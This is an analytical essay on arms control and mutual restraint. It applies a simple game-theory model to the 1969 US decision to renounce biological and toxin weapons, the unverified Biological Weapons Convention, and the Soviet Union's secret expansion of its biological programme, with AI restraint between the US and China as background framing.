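# When rival states believe a technology offers no unilateral advantage

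## What "no unilateral advantage" means

Rival states usually compete in every kind of weapon they can afford, but they have occasionally held back. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but they also agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica, signed a ban on biological weapons and gave up nearly all defence against long-range missiles. A common explanation is that neither government expected to gain by going ahead alone. The same idea now comes up in debates about whether the United States and China could hold back from building the most powerful AI systems.

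A *unilateral advantage* is the net benefit a state gets from having a technology that its rival lacks. A government may expect no such advantage for several different reasons. It matters which one it has in mind, because the reasons stop holding under different conditions and call for different kinds of agreement.

*Arms control* means agreed limits between states on developing, making, placing or using weapons. The modern theory dates from around 1960, when American strategists tried to explain why enemies should agree on anything military. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the best-known answer in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, spending less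 on the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. States rarely act on these interests. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. It can explain why a state does not fire a weapon it has, which is a separate question from why a state forgoes a weapon it could have.

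*Verification* is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement, using methods that range from satellites to inspectors on the ground. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to agreements is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting side where to strike. According to the paper, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

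### A small model

A toy model helps distinguish the cases. Its numbers are illustrative and have not been measured. Two states each either build a technology or abstain. Building costs *c*. Having the technology is worth *v*, including any civilian use, whatever the rival does, and a further *b* if the rival lacks it. A state that abstains while its rival builds loses *d*. If both abstain, each gets 0. The table shows one state's payoff.

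| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | *v* − *c* | *v* + *b* − *c* |
| **State abstains** | −*d* | 0 |

The right-hand column shows whether a state gains by building alone. It does if the unilateral advantage, *v* + *b* − *c*, is above 0. The left-hand column shows whether a state does better by building when its rival builds. It does if *v* − *c* is greater than −*d*, or equivalently if *v* + *d* exceeds *c*. Comparing the top left entry with the bottom right one shows whether the two states would rather both build than both abstain, and they would if *v* exceeds *c*. The states are in one of five games, depending on which of these conditions hold.

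| Game | Conditions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining is always best | *v* + *b* < *c* and *v* + *d* < *c* | Neither builds, whatever it expects of the other |
| Assurance game, or stag hunt | *v* + *b* < *c* but *v* + *d* > *c* | Each abstains if it trusts the other to, and builds if it does not |
| Prisoner's dilemma | *v* + *b* > *c* and *v* + *d* > *c*, but *v* < *c* | Both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had |
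| Deadlock | *v* > *c* | Both build, and both prefer that to neither building |
| Chicken | *v* + *b* > *c* but *v* + *d* < *c* | Each wants to build alone, and gives way if sure that the other will build |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) made a standard analogy for arms races. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but the hunt can still fail because a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a rabbit first.

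If *c* is 3, *v* is 0, *b* is 1 and *d* is 5, a state that builds alone gets 0 + 1 − 3 = −2, so building offers no unilateral advantage. From best to worst, the outcomes are mutual disarmament (0), being armed alone (−2), an arms race (−3) and being disarmed alone (−5), which is the order Jervis gives for the stag hunt. Neither state wants this weapon, but each will build it if it expects the other to, because building then means a loss of 3 and abstaining means a loss of 5.

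If *v* rises to 4, building alone brings 2, building together brings 1, and abstaining while the rival builds still loses 5. The states are now in deadlock and gain nothing from a ban, although the military quantities *b* and *d* have not changed. For values of *v* between 2 and 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. So a technology that rivals would happily leave alone can become one that no treaty will stop, purely because somebody finds a civilian use for it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the difficulty that almost all technology has both military and civilian applications, and states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. A ban on one military application can still make sense, because *v* may be close to zero for that application alone.

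How much verification the states need also depends on the game. If abstaining is always best, they need none. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside in their model as uninteresting, since a state that would not arm anyway needs no deal. In an assurance game, each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, and Jervis notes that inspectors can relieve immediate worries and give warning of later ones. A prisoner's dilemma requires more verification, because each side would gain from undetected cheating.

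The model assumes two identical states that choose once, but real states choose repeatedly, and Jervis points out that endless repetition can make cooperation reasonable even in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) went further and argued that neither game usually gives an adequate picture of why states come into conflict when no authority stands above them. The model also takes as given the numbers that governments argue over. In the model's terms, American officials and scientists disagreed about *d* when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe.

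### Four grounds for the belief

The simplest reason to expect no advantage from a technology is that it is of little use. Both *v* and *b* are then small, and almost any cost outweighs them. Jervis adds that even an effective weapon may bring little if its owner cannot turn the military edge into a political gain or does not much want that gain. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Washington think tank's survey of past attempts at arms control, concludes that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. The United States came to see biological weapons this way before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. But a weapon that is redundant in one state's arsenal may be another state's only means to some end, and CNAS reports that weapons with no substitute are hard to ban.

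A state may also believe that a weapon would be useful but that its rival would cancel the gain. In that case *b* is large at first and shrinks as the rival responds. For defences, the test is the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount a defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. If the ratio is 3, the defender must spend three billion dollars to cancel each additional billion the attacker spends on missiles, so a defender with a similar budget cannot keep up. Such reasoning lay behind American support for the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming long-range missiles or their warheads. The belief that a defence gives no lasting advantage holds only while the ratio stays high, and a cheaper interceptor could lower it. The belief also depends on the rival having the money and the will to respond, so it does not apply to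 weapons aimed at a much poorer state.

In other cases, a state has little use for a place or technology but cares a great deal about keeping it from a rival. The value of keeping the rival out, apart from any use the state would make of the thing itself, is its *denial value*. In the worked example above, a state gains nothing from ownership but loses 5 if its rival becomes the owner. The usual historical example is Antarctica, where a 1959 treaty banned military bases.

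Denial value can just as easily start a scramble. In 1903 a British memorandum assessed a possible railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost, and if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis observes that it left out the possibility that neither side would build. Omitting that outcome, the bottom right entry of the table, makes an assurance game look like a plain case for going first.

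The remaining reason is that building the technology harms the builder. It might cause an accident, a leak or upheaval at home; Jervis remarks that victory as well as defeat can set off changes that a government does not want. These harms all count toward *c*, and if *c* is high enough, a state does best to abstain even when its rival goes ahead. Arguments that superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, could escape its developers' control are of this kind. They would lose their force if somebody found a safe way to build it, or merely persuaded a government that they had.

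Harm of this kind may also cross borders. To include this in the model, suppose a rival's building inflicts a loss *h* on the other state whether or not that state builds too. Since *h* is subtracted from both entries in the left-hand column, it does not affect whether the state should build in response. But it has a large effect on what the state would give up or risk to stop the rival. A government could be quite sure that it should not build and still be very worried about a neighbour that does.

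### Advantage short of a decisive one

Each of these grounds differs from the claim that nobody could win outright. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Few weapons have offered one, and states have built the others anyway. When *c* is 3, *v* is 0, *d* is 5 and *b* is raised to 4, the unilateral advantage is 1. That may be far too small to dominate anybody, but it turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides build and each loses 3.

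Poison gas is an example of a weapon that is useful but not decisive. CNAS points out that the mere threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down, narrows their vision and spoils their aim. Despite this real military benefit, states have mostly refrained from using gas because they weighed the benefit against the suffering it causes and the likelihood of retaliation in kind.

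A state could also be able to gain a commanding lead but be unwise to take it, as when *b* is 20 and *c* is 30. Rivals may therefore pursue a technology even if it would not be decisive, and they should not necessarily race for one that would be.

### Whose belief it is

So far both states have faced the same numbers and known it. Suppose instead that one government puts *b* at 1 and its rival puts it at 4 for the same weapon, with *c*, *v* and *d* still at 3, 0 and 5. The rival expects to gain 1 by building alone, so it builds. If the first government notices, it builds too, and both lose 3. If it assumes that its rival shares its view and doesn't check, it loses 5. A state can therefore be right that a weapon is pointless for it and still be exposed to a rival that builds one.

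*Mutual belief* protects both sides: each holds the belief and knows that the other holds it. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows what can happen without that knowledge, using the same table as above but without *v*. Each government knows its own cost of building and can only guess the other's. Suppose the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4, *d* is 5, and *b* is only 0.1. One government in forty then has a cost below 0.1 and will build regardless. A government with a cost of 0.2 would prefer that nobody built, but a one-in-forty chance of losing 5 is enough to make it build. That raises the share of builders to about one in eighteen, which leads governments with costs up to 0.37 to build, and so on. By the twelfth round of this reasoning every government builds, though thirty-nine in forty would have preferred that neither side did.

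The spiral continues until every government builds if, at every cost level, *d* times the share of governments with costs below that level is at least as large as the cost itself. The example meets this condition. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the spiral cannot start if both sides know one side's preferences, and that talks without any means of enforcement can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, provided that governments determined to build are rare enough.

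Some evidence suggests that the superpowers misread each other in roughly this way. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared survey answers from the United States Senate with answers from stand-ins for the Soviet elite, and reviewed both governments' declarations. Plous concluded that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma": each side most wanted both to disarm, but believed the other most wanted to arm alone. The evidence about Soviet preferences is weak, because the stand-ins may not have answered as Soviet leaders would have, and governments can declare preferences they don't hold. The evidence about American preferences is stronger, but it shows only what one side thought it wanted.

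A treaty does not prove that both governments, or even one of them, believed a technology offered no unilateral advantage. States in a prisoner's dilemma can sign an agreement because verification makes cheating unprofitable, even though both still want the weapon. Defeated states sign because the victors force them to, and Vaynman's count includes the Treaty of Versailles. Some governments sign in order to deceive. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord with Britain, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, as an agreement Germany signed without intending to respect it.

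Even faithful compliance with a treaty is poor evidence that neither side saw an advantage in the weapon. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states often comply so well because they draw up treaties that require little of them. A treaty might require little because neither side saw an advantage in the weapon, but it could equally be because the parties avoided restricting whatever they did value.

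States may share this belief without having a treaty. Vaynman argues that states which expect their interests to align can restrain themselves informally, without monitoring, and that they turn to formal agreements when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other. If so, signing a treaty may sometimes be a sign that a mutual belief has begun to weaken.

Critics of arms control think the search for shared restraint is naive. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. This objection seems right for deadlock, and for a prisoner's dilemma without good verification. It does not apply to weapons that the rival considers useless, but it is hard to find out which weapons those are. A treaty's text is little help. Better evidence includes what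 officials wrote to one another before signing, whether the state had already stopped work on the weapon voluntarily, and whether it kept building the weapon in secret after signing.

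## Why the United States judged biological weapons to be of little use

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before any government signed the BWC. The minutes and memoranda in which American officials argued about the decision are now public. These records are better evidence of the officials' motives than public statements, because the officials were writing for each other in secret and had less reason than usual to disguise their motives.

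### How the review began

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, about US chemical and biological programmes and the country's "public posture" on them. Laird wanted the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets senior foreign and military officials, to consider the matter immediately. He expected criticism of the programmes to grow, according to Wampler's (2001) annotated collection of the documents, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author on *Strategy and Arms Control*, had joined Kissinger's staff by then and backed an early study.

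Kissinger (1969) ordered the study on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59). He gave the State and Defense Departments, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the president's science adviser and the government's arms control agency until 5 September to work out what threat these weapons posed, when the United States might use them and what limits it should accept. Nixon later said that there had been no such review for over 15 years.

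The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the papers from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Laird had asked for the views of every interested part of the department. His civilian staff recommended that the United States keep only defensive research on biological weapons, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the full capability.

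The NSC eventually considered four options for the United States: keeping all its biological weapons, keeping only those meant to make people ill without killing them, doing research for both attack and defence, or doing research for defence alone. On 17 November Kissinger told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured research for defence alone.

### The case against the weapon

A study by the President's Science Advisory Committee had already recommended that the United States renounce biological attack, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the study's findings in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. The NSC staff used the same reasoning throughout the papers they prepared that month.

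The first objection to biological weapons was that they act slowly. DuBridge told the NSC on 18 November that a biological attack might need two weeks to take effect, and the reply another two. A general trying to halt an advancing army cannot wait that long. The delay matters much less in an attack on a city during a long war, and Kissinger thought the major use would be against centres of population over a period of time.

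The effects were also hard to predict. National Security Council (NSC) staff wrote that nobody could be confident of confining them even to a large target area. DuBridge said the scientists did not know how an outbreak would spread. Kissinger told the NSC that even the existing milder weapon was "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

These two defects made the weapon a poor means of retaliation. A government would first have to recognize that an outbreak was an attack and find out who was responsible. It would then have to strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill, and by then the enemy might have protected its people. The threat of such slow and doubtful retaliation in kind could hardly deter anyone. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* called the idea of deterring or retaliating with biological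 weapons "doubtful at best".

The United States also had nuclear weapons, which could serve the same purpose faster and more reliably. At the October discussion, recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, answered that it would depend on how much destruction one wanted.

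In his public statement, Nixon put most weight on lasting hazards, warning that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. Only this premise implies that the weapon endangers its owner, and it had the least evidence behind it. DuBridge had told the NSC only that the scientists were unsure about possible epidemics. A risk that nobody can bound may still be a good reason to forgo a weapon, particularly one with so little expected benefit.

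### The Joint Chiefs' reply

The Joint Chiefs argued that a president should have an option short of nuclear war, not that biological weapons were better than nuclear ones. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, told the NSC that without a biological arsenal the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, and that a nuclear reply risked escalation. The programme cost only $7 million a year. Nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. If the United States closed its production plant, reopening it would take two to three years.

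At the October meeting, Vannoy had argued that if the superpowers one day agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. This is a fair objection to the claim that nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant, because that claim depends on the United States keeping a large nuclear arsenal. But the objection carried little weight in 1969, when each side had thousands of warheads and no agreement to limit them.

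In terms of the model in the previous section, the two camps disagreed about *d*, the loss a state suffers by abstaining while its rival builds. The Joint Chiefs thought an American arsenal would prevent much of that loss by deterring a Soviet attack or answering it in kind. Their opponents thought the United States would be just as exposed with the weapon as without it. On that view, the danger from a Soviet programme belonged under *h*, the harm a rival's building does whether or not the state builds too, so it gave the United States no reason to build.

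General Wheeler gave way within a single meeting. He began by saying that the Joint Chiefs believed the country must retain its stockpile and the option of further production. After DuBridge questioned the weapons' military value, Wheeler said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal defensive research programme. Nearly everyone else wanted the same. The minutes, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, do not record a reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that the Chiefs had a much larger chemical programme to protect and chose to fight for that.

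### What the field trials had shown

Biological weapons nevertheless worked, and Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. The NSC staff wrote that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. Vannoy said that such a weapon would be "highly effective on a civilian population", and nobody at the meeting disagreed. The army had rehearsed attacks with simulated agents in American cities, including in the New York subway. *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a history of the programme, points out that the army's secret field trials had demonstrated the power to kill on a mass scale.

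The judgment that the weapon was of little use therefore applied specifically to the United States. The NSC staff classed lethal biological weapons as purely anti-population weapons, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could already destroy cities on a timetable it controlled. The staff also believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce biological agents. When Kissinger asked at the October meeting whether countries could acquire a biological capability before a nuclear one, everyone agreed that they could. For a state without nuclear weapons, *b*, the extra benefit of having a weapon that a rival lacks, might be large, because even an unreliable threat to an enemy's cities is valuable to a government that has no other way to threaten them.

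The United States, as the strongest military power, therefore had a reason to want all biological weapons to disappear. It gained almost nothing from its own stocks, while a cheap weapon that could kill a city's population might make a weaker state its equal. In the terms of the previous section, biological weapons had a high denial value for the United States and little other value. Nobody in the minutes states this conclusion, but Kissinger came close when he observed that high-level interest in a weapon could raise its priority, and that the low priority of the biological programme was therefore "a form of tacit arms control". Nixon also said in his statement that he hoped others would follow the American example.

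The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology objects that this example sent other governments a misleading signal, because the official reasons suggested that biological weapons were of little use when the trials had shown the opposite. If those governments had believed the official reasons, the signal would have worked even though it was misleading.

 

A government that had its own trial results, or fewer alternatives to biological weapons, had no reason to believe American claims that these weapons were of little use. The Soviet Union evidently did not believe those claims, and it went on to expand its programme in secret.

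American officials had little idea what Moscow thought. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the October meeting that the agency had no information on Soviet plans and that the intelligence it did have was "at best ambiguous". It knew of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but of none with biological ones. The officials were judging what biological weapons were worth to the United States, which did not require knowing the Soviet view. The 1969 decision is therefore good evidence of the American belief but no evidence that Moscow shared it.

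### Why chemical weapons survived the same review

The officials who reviewed biological weapons also reviewed chemical weapons in the same months, and decided to keep the chemical weapons. The United States had the same nuclear arsenal and faced the same outside critics in both cases, so comparing the two decisions helps to show which arguments against biological weapons mattered.

Redundancy with nuclear weapons cannot have been enough by itself to make the United States give up biological weapons, because Nixon kept chemical weapons despite similar doubts about their use. Opponents of chemical weapons argued that tactical nuclear weapons already deterred a chemical attack. Kissinger found it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if the Soviet bloc attacked Western Europe, and the staff of the National Security Council doubted that chemical weapons would ever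 be used in a European war without nuclear weapons being used too.

Chemical and biological weapons differed mainly in their value for retaliation. Chemical weapons act quickly and in a limited area, so an army can answer a gas attack with gas and force the attacker to fight in masks and protective clothing too. Officials also had firmer evidence of a Soviet chemical threat than of a biological one. They generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones, though the CIA could not say by how much.

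Wheeler told the NSC that if both sides had the equipment, "neither would have the advantage". On this view, a weapon offers no unilateral advantage as long as both sides have it. The National Security Council's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group* later made the same case, in the 1970s, arguing that the ability to retaliate with chemical weapons would limit any hope an enemy had of gaining a significant advantage by using them first. A government that reasons this way keeps its stockpile so that its rival has nothing to gain.

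The biological programme was also much smaller than the chemical one. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, while Wheeler measured the biological stocks in pounds. A small programme has few defenders, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of how useful each weapon was judged to be. Laird also had a tactical reason to separate them. Laird told the NSC that people who opposed biological warfare tended to oppose chemical warfare too, and that treating the two together was "a bad trap". Giving up biological weapons, which Laird thought had no deterrent value, could help to save the chemical weapons that Laird thought did deter.

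Nixon accepted the distinction. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger signed on 25 November, abolished the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". The United States would keep chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, but would not use them first. It would renounce all biological warfare and confine itself to defensive research. Nixon announced the decisions the same day.

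### The toxin decision

The announcement left out toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. The omission soon caused trouble because it was unclear whether toxins were chemical weapons, which the United States could keep, or biological weapons, which it had just given up.

The officials leaned towards classifying toxins as chemical weapons. DuBridge argued in December that biological agents are distinguished by their ability to reproduce, which toxins lack. The officials could not agree on whether toxins would be militarily useful. When Kissinger's review group met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger reasoned that the United States had renounced the first use of chemical weapons, so it could use toxins only in retaliation. An enemy who had started a toxin war would presumably have masks ready, which would make retaliation less effective. Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's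 office, agreed, but Vannoy thought that other toxins then in prospect might have greater potential.

The Pentagon split again. On 12 February David Packard, Laird's deputy, sent Kissinger a memorandum that supported research into making toxins chemically. Packard attached the Joint Chiefs' case for keeping the option to develop and stockpile toxins made by either chemical or biological processes. Nixon followed neither recommendation, and on 14 February the White House announced that the United States would give up all toxin weapons, however they were made, and keep only defensive research.

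The documents do not record Nixon's reasons, but one option had an obvious political problem. It would have banned a poison made by bacteria but allowed the same poison made in a chemical plant, which would have been hard to explain to a public that had just welcomed the end of germ warfare. DuBridge had already urged good publicity for the destruction of the biological stocks so that the world would keep believing in the new policy, and the review group had asked for a draft public justification of every option. Military advice was still divided, so Nixon probably based his decision on the wish to protect November's success.

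### Military judgment and good publicity

If politics decided the toxin question, it might also have decided the larger question of biological weapons. The Vietnam War had made chemical and biological weapons an embarrassment. DuBridge warned Kissinger of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that the American delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government had no settled position.

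Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, brought the critics' case to the White House. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, and he and Kissinger renewed contact after running into each other at an airport. Meselson then gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness, as Wampler recounts. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* also lists a paper that Meselson circulated privately that September on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war. Meselson's influence is difficult to judge because the government's own scientists were giving Kissinger much the same advice.

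Nixon wanted credit for the decision. At the NSC meeting he called the public relations aspect very important and asked for a statement in time for the Monday papers. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff to stress that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, could not have done it. But neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that neither considered it a great strategic choice.

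Publicity explains why the review took place in 1969 and why the announcement was so prominent, but not which weapons Nixon gave up. Critics of the war were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, yet Nixon exempted both from the new restrictions because the armed forces found them useful. He also kept the lethal chemical stockpile. Public pressure was enough to remove a weapon only where most of the president's advisers already thought it had little military value.

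### A ban without inspectors

Britain had meanwhile proposed an international ban. The draft convention it submitted to the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1969 covered only biological weapons and left chemical weapons for later. It did not provide for on-site inspections and relied on investigations of complaints under United Nations auspices. Ronald Spiers of the State Department told the October meeting that the draft had little support, mainly because it separated biological from chemical weapons.

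The American experts thought they could not check such a ban from a distance. Vannoy said that the United States had "zero capability" to detect production without inspectors on the ground, and Proctor agreed. Kissinger added that only an obtrusive inspection could show whether a plant was making biological weapons, and that it would be even harder to tell whether the work was for attack or defence. When he asked whether the United States would mind such inspections at home, Spiers foresaw "complications". The two governments faced the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections able to catch a cheat also expose more than the host wants to show.

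For most weapons, the difficulty of verification would have ended the discussion. But William Cargo of the State Department said verification became "less acute" if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, and his colleague Richard Pedersen added that it could then support a treaty for whatever benefit the treaty brought. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States will not build the weapon either way, and that the chance of a Soviet programme is 60 per cent without a treaty and 50 per cent with an unverified one. If *h* is the loss from a Soviet programme, signing reduces the United States' expected loss from 0.6*h* to 0.5*h* without its giving up any weapon it wanted to keep.

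The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that an unverified treaty is better than none, not that cheating would be harmless. If *h* includes the death of a city's population, even a modest chance of a secret programme is serious, and a government might reasonably give up a good deal for inspections that reduced it. Nixon assured the public that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching foreign programmes, but less than four weeks earlier Vannoy and Proctor had told Kissinger that the agencies could learn little about those programmes.

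Some officials argued that the precedent of accepting the British draft might weaken American opposition to unverifiable terms in other agreements. In practice the government treated those agreements separately. When it considered limits on chemical weapons in the 1970s, National Security Council staff again warned that nobody could reliably verify them. Verification posed much the same problem as it had for biological weapons, but this time the United States had an arsenal that it wanted to keep.

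The BWC, which governments signed in April 1972, follows from this attitude. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, or weapons designed to use them. They must destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. The convention provided for no inspectors or organisation to check compliance. It also allows defensive research, which is hard to tell from preparation for attack. Nixon's decision had permitted work on offensive aspects where defence required it, and Vannoy acknowledged in January 1970 that the other side could not tell the difference without fairly full inspection.

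Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. Later attempts to add verification to the convention met the same objections as in 1969. In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected a protocol on monitoring and compliance. Wampler reports that the administration doubted the ban could be verified and feared the protocol would put American defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk.

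## Why the Soviet Union did not share that judgment

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, only months after deciding to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of work that had begun in 1928. Also in 1971, the Soviet government dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons. By Leitenberg's account, the expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian one.

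Both governments could sign the treaty because neither expected to lose anything by it. In the model from the first section, *b* is the extra benefit of having the weapon alone. American officials thought *b* was too small to justify the cost, and Soviet officials evidently disagreed. The United States did not want the weapon it was giving up, while the Soviet Union did not intend to comply and the treaty provided no inspectors to catch it.

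### A decision without documents

It is much harder to find out why Soviet officials valued the weapon than why American officials did not, partly because the documents on the decision remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists and managers in the programme's civilian part, some of whom defected. They lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership reached its decisions, and they often repeated what military colleagues had told them. Researchers have obtained some Central Committee papers, but these date from 1986 to 1992. Every explanation of the decision is therefore a reconstruction. Even the date of the decision is uncertain, and Zilinskas places it between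 1969 and 1971.

### The promise of genetic engineering

American officials had judged the biological weapons of 1969, which were slow, unpredictable and a poor means of retaliation. Soviet scientists proposed to their government that new methods of genetic engineering be used to make disease agents better suited to military purposes than any found in nature. The Soviet programme's later research followed this plan, so its backers clearly wanted to overcome the old drawbacks.

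The programme's advocates had little evidence when they made the case. The experiments that founded genetic engineering came in 1972 and 1973, after the leadership had decided on the programme. Soviet biologists had seen earlier signs of these advances, and one of them, Aleksandr Baev, later recalled noticing an American paper of November 1969. The leadership was relying on a promise of new weapons, and progress was slow. Leitenberg found that Soviet stocks in 1990 still consisted of the older, unmodified agents. Soviet officials could therefore have agreed with the Americans about the existing weapon and still have wanted the programme, because they expected the weapon to change.

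The Soviets also seem to have had another use for biological weapons in mind. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, the military argued that if no adversary knew of the new weapons, none could prepare a defence, and the Soviet Union would have an advantage in a nuclear war and in the recovery afterwards. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so this plan gave up deterrence, the purpose for which American officials had found biological weapons so unsuitable. The plan was clearly meant to gain a unilateral advantage, since it depended on the other side neither having such weapons nor suspecting that the Soviet Union did.

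The plan is an imperfect guide to what the generals wanted. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet military ever acquired a means of striking the continental United States with these weapons, and concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Many of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for a joint history of the programme also named China, because they thought nuclear weapons alone would not be enough against its huge population. These scientists had never seen the war plans and were guessing. But Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and a general later recalled three staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. With China as a neighbour, the Soviet government might well have seen a use for these weapons that Washington did not.

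### A scientist and a general

Zilinskas credits two men above all with promoting the new programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who joined the Soviet Academy of Sciences as a full member in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Until 1964 the state had suppressed ordinary genetics in favour of a false theory of heredity, for which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had won Stalin's support with doctored data. Most Soviet microbiologists of the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology. Catching up with the West would take a great deal of money, and Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that only the military could get it quickly.

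According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging the use of modern biotechnology in weapons. He reportedly modelled it on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy. Ovchinnikov also reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal.

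The case for Ovchinnikov's influence doesn't depend on it, though. Former weapons scientists almost all said that Ovchinnikov had done most to win over the leadership. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, an admirer, gave much the same account but described the aim as the country's "biosecurity". Several of the scientists added that Ovchinnikov took no personal interest in weapons and wanted political power and money for favoured laboratories. In 1974 the government followed its secret military order with another that promoted the same science in medicine, agriculture and industry. Ovchinnikov wanted this civilian science and had become the patron of a weapon that had no civilian value of its own.

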